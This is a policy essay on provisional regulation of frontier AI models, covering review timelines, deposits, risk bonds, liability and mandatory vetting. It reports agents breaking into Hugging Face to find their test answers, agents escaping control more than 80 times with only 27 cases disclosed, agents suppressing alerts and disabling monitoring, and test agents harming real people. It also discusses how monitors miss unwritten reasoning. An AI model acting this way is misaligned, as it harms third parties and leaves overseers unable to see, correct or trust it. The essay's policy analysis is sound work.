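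A regulator can settle narrow questions about safeguards much more quickly, while the model is still current. In June, Anthropic and the government took 18 days to examine a bypass, train a new classifier and agree to lift the restrictions.

Writing the rules can take longer than a model stays current. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a significant US federal rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and another review of up to 90 days. Together, these stages can take 240 days, not counting the time officials spend drafting the rule and answering the comments. Complex rules can need 180 days for comments alone.

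Congress can waive these steps, and agencies can skip the comment period in an emergency or for some military and foreign affairs matters. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 audit finding that agencies issued about a third of rules without advance notice. But agencies that skip the comment period risk having the rule blocked, as happened during the pandemic when a court found that an agency had wrongly claimed this exception for a federal mask requirement on public transport. An AI agency would also have to support its safety thresholds with evidence, and that evidence might be out of date by the time the rule took effect.

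### What a regulator can take back

A developer that hosts its own model can limit or withdraw it almost immediately. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the government's letter. Withdrawal stops further use but does not undo what people have already done with the model, such as finding a flaw in somebody's software.

Withdrawal also becomes more expensive over time. A firm might build its customer service around one model, retrain its staff and check the results for months. If a regulator then withdraws the model, the firm has to repeat much of that work with a replacement that may be worse. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp similarly became harder to reverse as the company integrated the two services. A regulator that waits two years for good evidence may no longer be able to act on it at a reasonable cost.

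A regulator has to act before a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Publication removes most of the government's power to act on the model, and so gives up what economists call the option value of waiting. But it also tends to improve public knowledge of the model, because independent researchers can study it without the developer's permission.

US constitutional law adds another difficulty. Mark and Scher expect a court to treat a licence for publishing weights as an administrative prior restraint, a permission that a speaker must obtain before speaking. Such a scheme normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal. The government would thus bear the burden of proof when it has the least evidence.

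Courts might not insist on direct proof of harm. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. A regulator worried about biological weapons could make a similar argument, but Mark and Scher think some courts would find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

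Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem, because an unreleased AI model is still dangerous if someone can steal it. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and endangers nobody.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) cites a legal complaint that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services. Its investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

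Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026).

An obligation that began at release would not have covered this incident. Limiting the number of customers would not have helped, since the models had none. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make that decision. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would reach development and internal use, but only where officials found an imminent catastrophic risk. The intrusion was serious, but it fell far short of what the bill counts as catastrophic.

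California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If so, that is a reason to apply testing rules to every developer.

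Government testers have had a similar accident. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given them internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

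Testing a model in a sealed environment is safer, but it may miss what the model would do with real access. For hacking in particular, a more realistic test can put more people outside the laboratory at risk. A regulator that requires more evidence before release therefore has to consider the danger of collecting it, as medical regulators do when they approve trials on patients.

### Can a regulator rely on the developer's records?

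California alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests more than 80 times, that the company admitted this to investigators, and that it had told the public about only 27 of these cases. If the complaint is accurate, the public record included about a third of them. OpenAI may have had reasons for leaving some out, such as minor consequences or duplicate reports, but an outsider could not judge those reasons without seeing the full list.

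Developers may also miss some incidents. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A company may use a second AI model as a monitor to read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, but the monitor cannot read a step the agent does not write down.

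Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the institute's pre-deployment tests to track the properties that make monitoring possible. Many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute had warned in May that this was likely, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint also refers to OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

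Weaker monitoring makes a clean record less reassuring. If the monitor catches every incident, 12 months without a reported incident rule out a monthly incident chance above 22%. If it catches only half, the same record rules out only a chance above 44%. A decline in monitoring can also make incidents appear to fall. Suppose a model causes 100 incidents a month, and the share the monitor catches falls from 80% to 40%. Reported incidents fall from 80 to 40 a month, so the developer appears to have halved the problem even though the model causes as many incidents as before.

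Hiring outside assessors solves only part of this. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Assessors who could see only a model's answers tended to miss risks that deeper access might have revealed, but deeper access increases the chance of leaks. Public bodies such as the UK institute can test models more independently, but they still depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal incident records.

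### The comparison with drug licensing

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell asked whether approval regulation, in which a regulator bases its decision on tests the firm must run, would suit frontier AI. They argue that a simple copy of the drug system would fit AI badly.

The FDA can combine data on a drug's effects on thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Developers and their customers keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product and how far evidence about one version applies to another.

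The harms of AI are also harder to list. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they have statistical methods for estimating how common it is. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish AI dangers whose probability nobody can estimate from those nobody has imagined. Testers look mostly for what they have already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

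AI risks can also spread beyond the people who use the product and the country that approved it. Hugging Face's customers did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need to align their rules much more closely for AI than for drugs, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. They note that businesses adapting a model can change its risks but usually know less about the model than its developer does.

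Regulators can usually see that a drug trial is taking place, because the company has to register the drug and work with hospitals, but a developer can test an AI model privately. Even with drugs, the promised evidence may not arrive. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study commitments (31%).

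Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Drug regulation developed slowly. The 1906 US drug law let the government inspect and remove products only after they went on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Lighter rules on AI, such as duties to register models and report incidents, could similarly give regulators the experience they need for stricter ones.

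Two features of the AI industry make the comparison with drug regulation more favourable. First, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it and cloud providers may be able to detect it. Second, AI developers release new products more often than drug companies do. Drug companies have a reason to behave well because they will need the regulator's approval for their next product, so a regulator with a similar veto over AI models could have more influence over developers.

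In a 2025 paper, Mark and Scher make a stronger case for licensing. They would require approval for training as well as for release, which would cover testing accidents such as OpenAI's. They draw on aviation and nuclear power as well as medicine. A nuclear operator, for example, needs permission both to build a reactor and to run it, and must include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher admit that ordinary American rule-making may be too slow for AI and recommend that Congress let the agency move faster. They do not solve the problem of estimating a danger that has never occurred.

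Governments have usually acted after a disaster. The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Carpenter and Ezell likewise describe crises as part of how drug regulation developed, but warn that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape. Regulators could learn from the Grand Canyon collision because other aircraft kept flying and people could make them safer, but after a large enough AI catastrophe they might not be able to apply what they learned.

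## What would a provisional scheme for frontier models look like?

A provisional scheme for frontier models would probably limit access to a new model for a few weeks while independent testers examined it, and then lift, keep or tighten the limit. A refundable deposit could help pay for harm in the meantime, but it would give the developer little reason to hurry. None of the closest proposals has all eight parts of a provisional obligation, though several include useful elements.

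### Choosing the trigger

Computing power is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But better algorithms let later models do as much with less computing power, so ARI would have the regulator revise the threshold at fixed intervals and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

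A test result is a more direct sign of danger than the amount of computing used. Anthropic and OpenAI added biology safeguards in 2025 when they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, and a law could use the same standard. Used alone, this standard would reward light testing, since a company that runs few tests can truthfully report that it found nothing. To avoid this, a law could require developers to submit any model that crosses the computing threshold to a fixed set of tests, and a bad or inconclusive result would start the interim period.

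The tests should measure what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. Otherwise the regulator could restrict a model for an ability people can get elsewhere, as Anthropic argued happened to Fable 5.

A scheme also needs a trigger for problems that appear outside the tests. The FRONTIER Act defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of the model, as well as actual harm. A provisional scheme could use that definition to cover models still inside the company, as OpenAI's were when they attacked Hugging Face.

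### Why a deposit alone is weak

The interim burden could be money, limited access, extra safeguards, closer monitoring or some mixture. Money has the obvious attraction that the regulator can give it back. Suppose a developer lodges $1 billion for 45 days, the longest that a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. If the developer's capital costs 5% a year, the deposit costs it

$1 billion × 0.05 × 45/365 ≈ $6.2 million.

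If full release would earn $5 million a day and limited access halves that, the developer loses $112.5 million over the same 45 days. A deposit would have to be about $18 billion to cost the developer as much.

The deposit therefore gives developers little reason to produce evidence sooner. A developer that delivers its results a month late pays about $4 million more in capital costs, and might willingly do so to postpone bad news. Holding an environmental bond of the same size for five years would cost a firm $250 million at simple interest, but few frontier models stay current that long.

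Nor would a deposit make a judgment-proof developer much more careful, though it would keep some money available for victims.

Lost sales give a developer a strong incentive to produce evidence quickly, but the regulator collects no money that it could later refund. The government could pay compensation instead, but full compensation would remove that incentive. Leaving the losses uncompensated is unfair to a developer whose model proves safe. The best remedy is a short interim period, with compensation only for delays that the government causes.

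Extra safeguards are less burdensome than limiting access, and the developer can relax them after the review. Monitoring is even less burdensome and also produces evidence, although it may detect an attack too late to stop it.

### Evidence, review and the default rule

Because the interim period is short, the regulator should ask only for evidence that a team can produce in weeks. It would learn almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe from forty-five days without one, but it could find out how long skilled testers need to get past the safeguards, how much the model helps an attacker compared with existing tools, and what the first customers try to do with it.

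The developer has to supply the model and its internal records, but it should not choose or pay its examiners directly. ARI would pass examination fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap the share of an examiner's income that any one developer could provide, and rotate the examiners. Government teams would conduct all the examinations at first. If enough competent private verifiers emerged, each developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

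The reviewer could be a government agency or a licensed private body. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares the two. An agency can use classified information more easily, but it may be slow, and the White House may interfere with it. Private verifiers are further from politics, but they could end up approving models without real scrutiny because developers pay them.

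The reviewer also needs options between approval and refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could require further fine-tuning (additional training on selected data) and run some tests during training to find threats earlier.

If a provisional limit ends automatically at the review deadline, a developer that fears the result can send incomplete answers until time runs out. If the limit continues automatically, the regulator has little reason to finish the review. A better rule would continue the limit while the developer's evidence is late or incomplete, and end it if the regulator has the evidence and misses its deadline. Officials could abuse this rule by repeatedly asking for more tests, so the law should list the required evidence in advance and give officials a few days to say what is missing.

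ARI would put more pressure on the government in an emergency. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. Even if they did, the order would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. Outside emergencies, however, ARI would stop development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. These disputes would have no deadline, so a developer might concede a point it could have won rather than wait.

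### Bonds that investors buy

The "bond" in two recent proposals is a loan from investors, whereas a mining company's environmental bond is a guarantee. In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose that a developer sell bonds tied to a specified bad outcome from its system. An escrow account holds the investors' money. If the outcome occurs, the money compensates victims; otherwise the investors get it back with a return. The proposal addresses the erratic behaviour of current systems and does not cover human extinction.

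Investors would want a higher return from a riskier developer. In the model, an investor chooses between a safe asset that pays r for each dollar and a bond that pays R, or nothing if the bad outcome occurs. If p is the investor's estimate of the chance of that outcome and a measures dislike of risk, the two are equally attractive when

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

With a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04) and a = 1, a 2% chance of loss requires a return of about 7.8%, and a 5% chance requires about 14.1%. The developer can reduce this cost by making its system safer or, in most cases, by making it more predictable. Independent auditors would rate both safety and predictability.

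The developer would write its own definition of the bad outcome, and in theory investors would charge more for a vague one. But a definition so narrow that it almost never applies would also make the bond safe and cheap. Auditors would have to catch this, and someone would have to pay them. Papyshev and colleagues suggest that a neutral body assign auditors in rotation so that developers cannot pick lenient ones.

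Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, apply a similar idea to disasters. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer would sell similar bonds and pay investors a yearly amount, part of which would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. Reti and Weil guess that expected losses would be 2% of the cover each year and that investors would want a further four to six times that, for a total of 10% to 14%. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, this would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Reti runs a startup that measures AI risk, according to the AI Frontiers profile *Daniel Reti*, so he would have a commercial interest in such an index.

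The trigger for payment is difficult to design. A court judgment is accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, is quick to detect but may not have caused much harm. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow when the event occurs and paying it out only after a court confirms liability. A disaster would probably also reduce the value of AI shares, so investors who held both the shares and the bonds would lose twice, which could make the bonds expensive to issue.

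### Liability after the harm

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry pay the damages a bankrupt developer cannot. Suppose a model causes $100 billion of damage and its developer can pay only $30 billion. Three other developers would cover the remaining $70 billion in proportion to their riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. If their shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, they would pay $35 billion, $21 billion and $14 billion.

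This would give each developer a reason to watch the others and to share safety tools. Friedman's main protection against recklessness is that rivals pay only after the responsible firm runs out of money. If the threshold were lower, the rivals' payments could be loans that the firm must repay. But developers guard their secrets, so they may see little of each other's safety work, and a disaster that bankrupted one could leave the others short of money too. Friedman also accepts that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable.

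Strict liability would deal with that last problem by making a developer pay even if it had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or major disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims could recover the whole amount from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and that company could then seek a share from the others.

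Other proposals would impose less liability, or shield developers from it. Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence, under which a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of legislation up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Strict liability may therefore be hard to pass.

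Even strict liability has limited effect if the worst harms are too large for anyone to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to make developers pay for that risk before such harms occur. Suppose a fault causes $1 million of harm but had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the larger disaster is $100 million, so a court could add punitive damages based on that figure to the $1 million. To do so, the court would have to estimate a probability that experts dispute.

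### Vetting, and which proposals settle anything

Sexton wants mandatory review before release, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. Decisions to block or release a model would have time limits and be reversible as far as possible, which makes the plan more provisional than ordinary licensing. Sexton does not say how long the limits should be. Sexton also objects that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

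ARI's version gives more detail on who examines what and would cover models that developers use only internally. The regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, but that would not resolve any particular model's status.

| Proposal | What the developer bears before any harm | Is there a true settlement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Bonds | A return to investors that rises with the estimated risk | No. The investors' money goes back to them or to victims, but there is no provisional decision to correct |
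| Catastrophe bonds with escrow | A yearly payment that varies with a safety index | Partly. A court confirms or reverses the first step, but the developer recovers none of its payments |
| Shared residual liability | Nothing except the threat of a bill | No |
| Strict liability | Nothing except the threat of a bill | No |
| Mandatory vetting (Third Way and ARI) | Delay, limited access or a halt | Partly. The regulator can lift the limit, but no money changes hands |

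None of these proposals would repay a developer whose model had been safe all along.

### One design, two reviews

An illustrative scheme could combine the FRONTIER Act's 45-day clock with Third Way's idea of early access for defenders. Suppose a new model would earn $5 million a day on full release. Tests cannot rule out that it would help unskilled attackers more than existing tools do, so the interim period begins.

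During that period the developer may sell only to customers that meet published security criteria, which halves its sales. It must also keep the weights private, monitor use and deposit $1 billion. The required evidence is due by day 30 and the decision by day 45. A court can grant the regulator one extension. If the regulator then clears the model, the government must pay the developer half of the sales it lost during the extension.

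In the favourable review, testers find that the model adds little to what attackers already have, and the regulator lifts the limit on day 40. The developer has lost $100 million in sales but gets its deposit back with 4% interest, which leaves it about $1.1 million short on the deposit if its capital costs 5%. If the regulator had needed an extension and cleared the model on day 70, the developer would have lost $175 million in sales and received about $31 million for the last 25 days.

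In the unfavourable review, testers find a quick way past the safeguards, which lets the model produce attacks that no other tool can. Criminals have also used a customer's stolen login to cause $40 million of damage. On day 40 the regulator keeps the limit in place and tells the developer what to fix. The deposit pays the victims and covers the $10 million cost of a second round of tests. The developer takes 20 days to build a better classifier, and the regulator clears the model 15 days later.

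| | Cleared on day 40 | Fault found on day 40, model cleared on day 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $100 million | $187.5 million |
| Payments from the deposit | None | $50 million |
| Deposit returned | $1 billion | $950 million |
| Capital cost that interest does not cover | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| Total cost to the developer | about $101 million | about $240 million |

A developer that foresaw the second outcome would gain by spending up to about $139 million on better safeguards before release. Most of that incentive comes from lost sales, and the deposit mainly ensures that the victims get paid.

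A developer should forfeit its deposit only for hiding evidence or breaking the access limits. If a bad result also led to forfeiture, a developer that suspected a fault would have a reason not to look for it, as in the model by Figueroa and colleagues. If the developer could not fix a fault, the access limits would stay, and the regulator would hold the deposit until the time for claims had passed.

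### Rich incumbents and new competitors

A large developer can lodge $1 billion easily, but a startup might be unable to raise it. If it could raise the money at 20% a year, the 45 days would cost it about $25 million, four times what the large company pays. Insurance may be no cheaper. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects insurers to charge more than 10% of the cover for catastrophic AI risks, if they offer it at all, or over $100 million a year for $1 billion. Trout works for an AI insurance company.

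Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Critics fear that rules meant for safety will entrench these companies. Stan reported that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the White House framework's preview, which gives this fear some support.

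A high threshold addresses part of the objection. ARI's threshold would exempt any company that spent less than $100 million on training in a year. The deposit could also depend on how many people can use the model, since a startup with 20 customers exposes fewer people to ordinary misuse than a company with millions. Admitting any customer that meets published criteria would be fairer than letting officials choose the customers. But lost sales would still hurt a newcomer more than a company with several older models on the market, and the main protection against that is a short interim period.

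### Moving abroad or publishing the weights first

A developer could move abroad to avoid the scheme, but it would probably still want American customers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would begin with voluntary reviews 30 days before release. Once its tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying. A company in London or Singapore would then face the same review as one in San Francisco. The Future of Life Institute's model liability bill would similarly apply if a resident of the state suffered the harm, wherever the developer was based.

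It is harder to prevent a developer from publishing the weights before the review. The obligation could begin during training and include a ban on publication until the final determination. The Future of Life Institute also proposes making a developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of its publishing the weights. Both measures would influence a company with American assets, but they would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights online and has nothing in the United States for a court to seize.

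A limit on an American model achieves less once an equally capable foreign one is free to download. The illustrative scheme allows for this by testing what the model adds to tools that already exist, so the regulator would lift the limit once foreign models had caught up, even though the danger remained. Altman's answer, according to Axios, is a US-led international body that would use access to frontier models and markets to make countries comply. That might work with allies but would be much harder with China.

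### Political misuse

A government could use an interim limit to reward friends or punish critics. Sexton notes that officials restricted Fable 5 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, and later lifted the restriction without ever explaining what had changed. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

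Several parts of the design would make it harder for officials to misuse the scheme. The regulator would have to run the same published tests on every model above the threshold, including those from companies the president favors. A court would review any extension, and the regulator would publish its reasons except where they would help attackers. The law should also allow only conditions that reduce the danger that prompted the limit, so that officials could not demand computing power or help with unrelated projects in return for lifting it.

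These rules would not stop a determined administration from using export controls instead, unless Congress prohibited this. But a clear legal process would make bypassing it easier to notice and harder to defend.

### Regulators without the skill to review

The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton, who wants at least $100 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it as tiny and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Such an office might miss a problem and clear a dangerous model, or keep limiting a safe one because it could not judge the evidence.

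Fees could cover much of the gap. If ten developers shared the $85 million, each would pay $8.5 million a year, which is less than four days of lost sales in the illustrative scheme. Interest on the deposits would be a worse source. At 4%, the regulator would need to hold about $2.1 billion all year to earn $85 million, and the regulator would have a reason to keep deposits longer than necessary.

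Funding does not immediately give a regulator experts, since developers pay very well for the same people. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules that national laboratories have, and setting up permanent teams to examine each developer, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Until those teams exist, the regulator should keep its questions narrow, because testing whether a known technique gets past a new classifier takes much less expertise than deciding whether a model is safe in general.

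### False comfort from a small bond

A $1 billion deposit would cover 0.8% of the $125 billion in damage that Friedman cites for Hurricane Katrina, and about 0.006% of the $16 trillion he cites as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Officials or customers might still mistake the deposit for proof that somebody has dealt with the risk.

Larger cover is possible but difficult. Trout warns that if a law requires only about $100 million of insurance and allows many exclusions, the largest companies will insure themselves through their own subsidiaries and little will change. Trout prefers a requirement limited to a few developers and to catastrophic harm, with a specialist insurer that those developers might own jointly. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its premiums based on what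 it finds. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of the pandemic.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government cover developers for losses too large for any insurer and charge them fees based on risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts. A one in 1,000 yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage would mean a fee of $1 billion a year. The fees are meant to make developers take care, and would not add up to enough to pay for the disaster. But experts disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or more. Fees based on the two estimates would differ at least fivefold, and no payment could compensate anyone for extinction.

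The regulator should therefore ignore the deposit when deciding who may use a model. It can base the deposit on the cost of ordinary damage that money can repair, such as the damage from a cyberattack, and rely on limited access and safeguards for anything worse.
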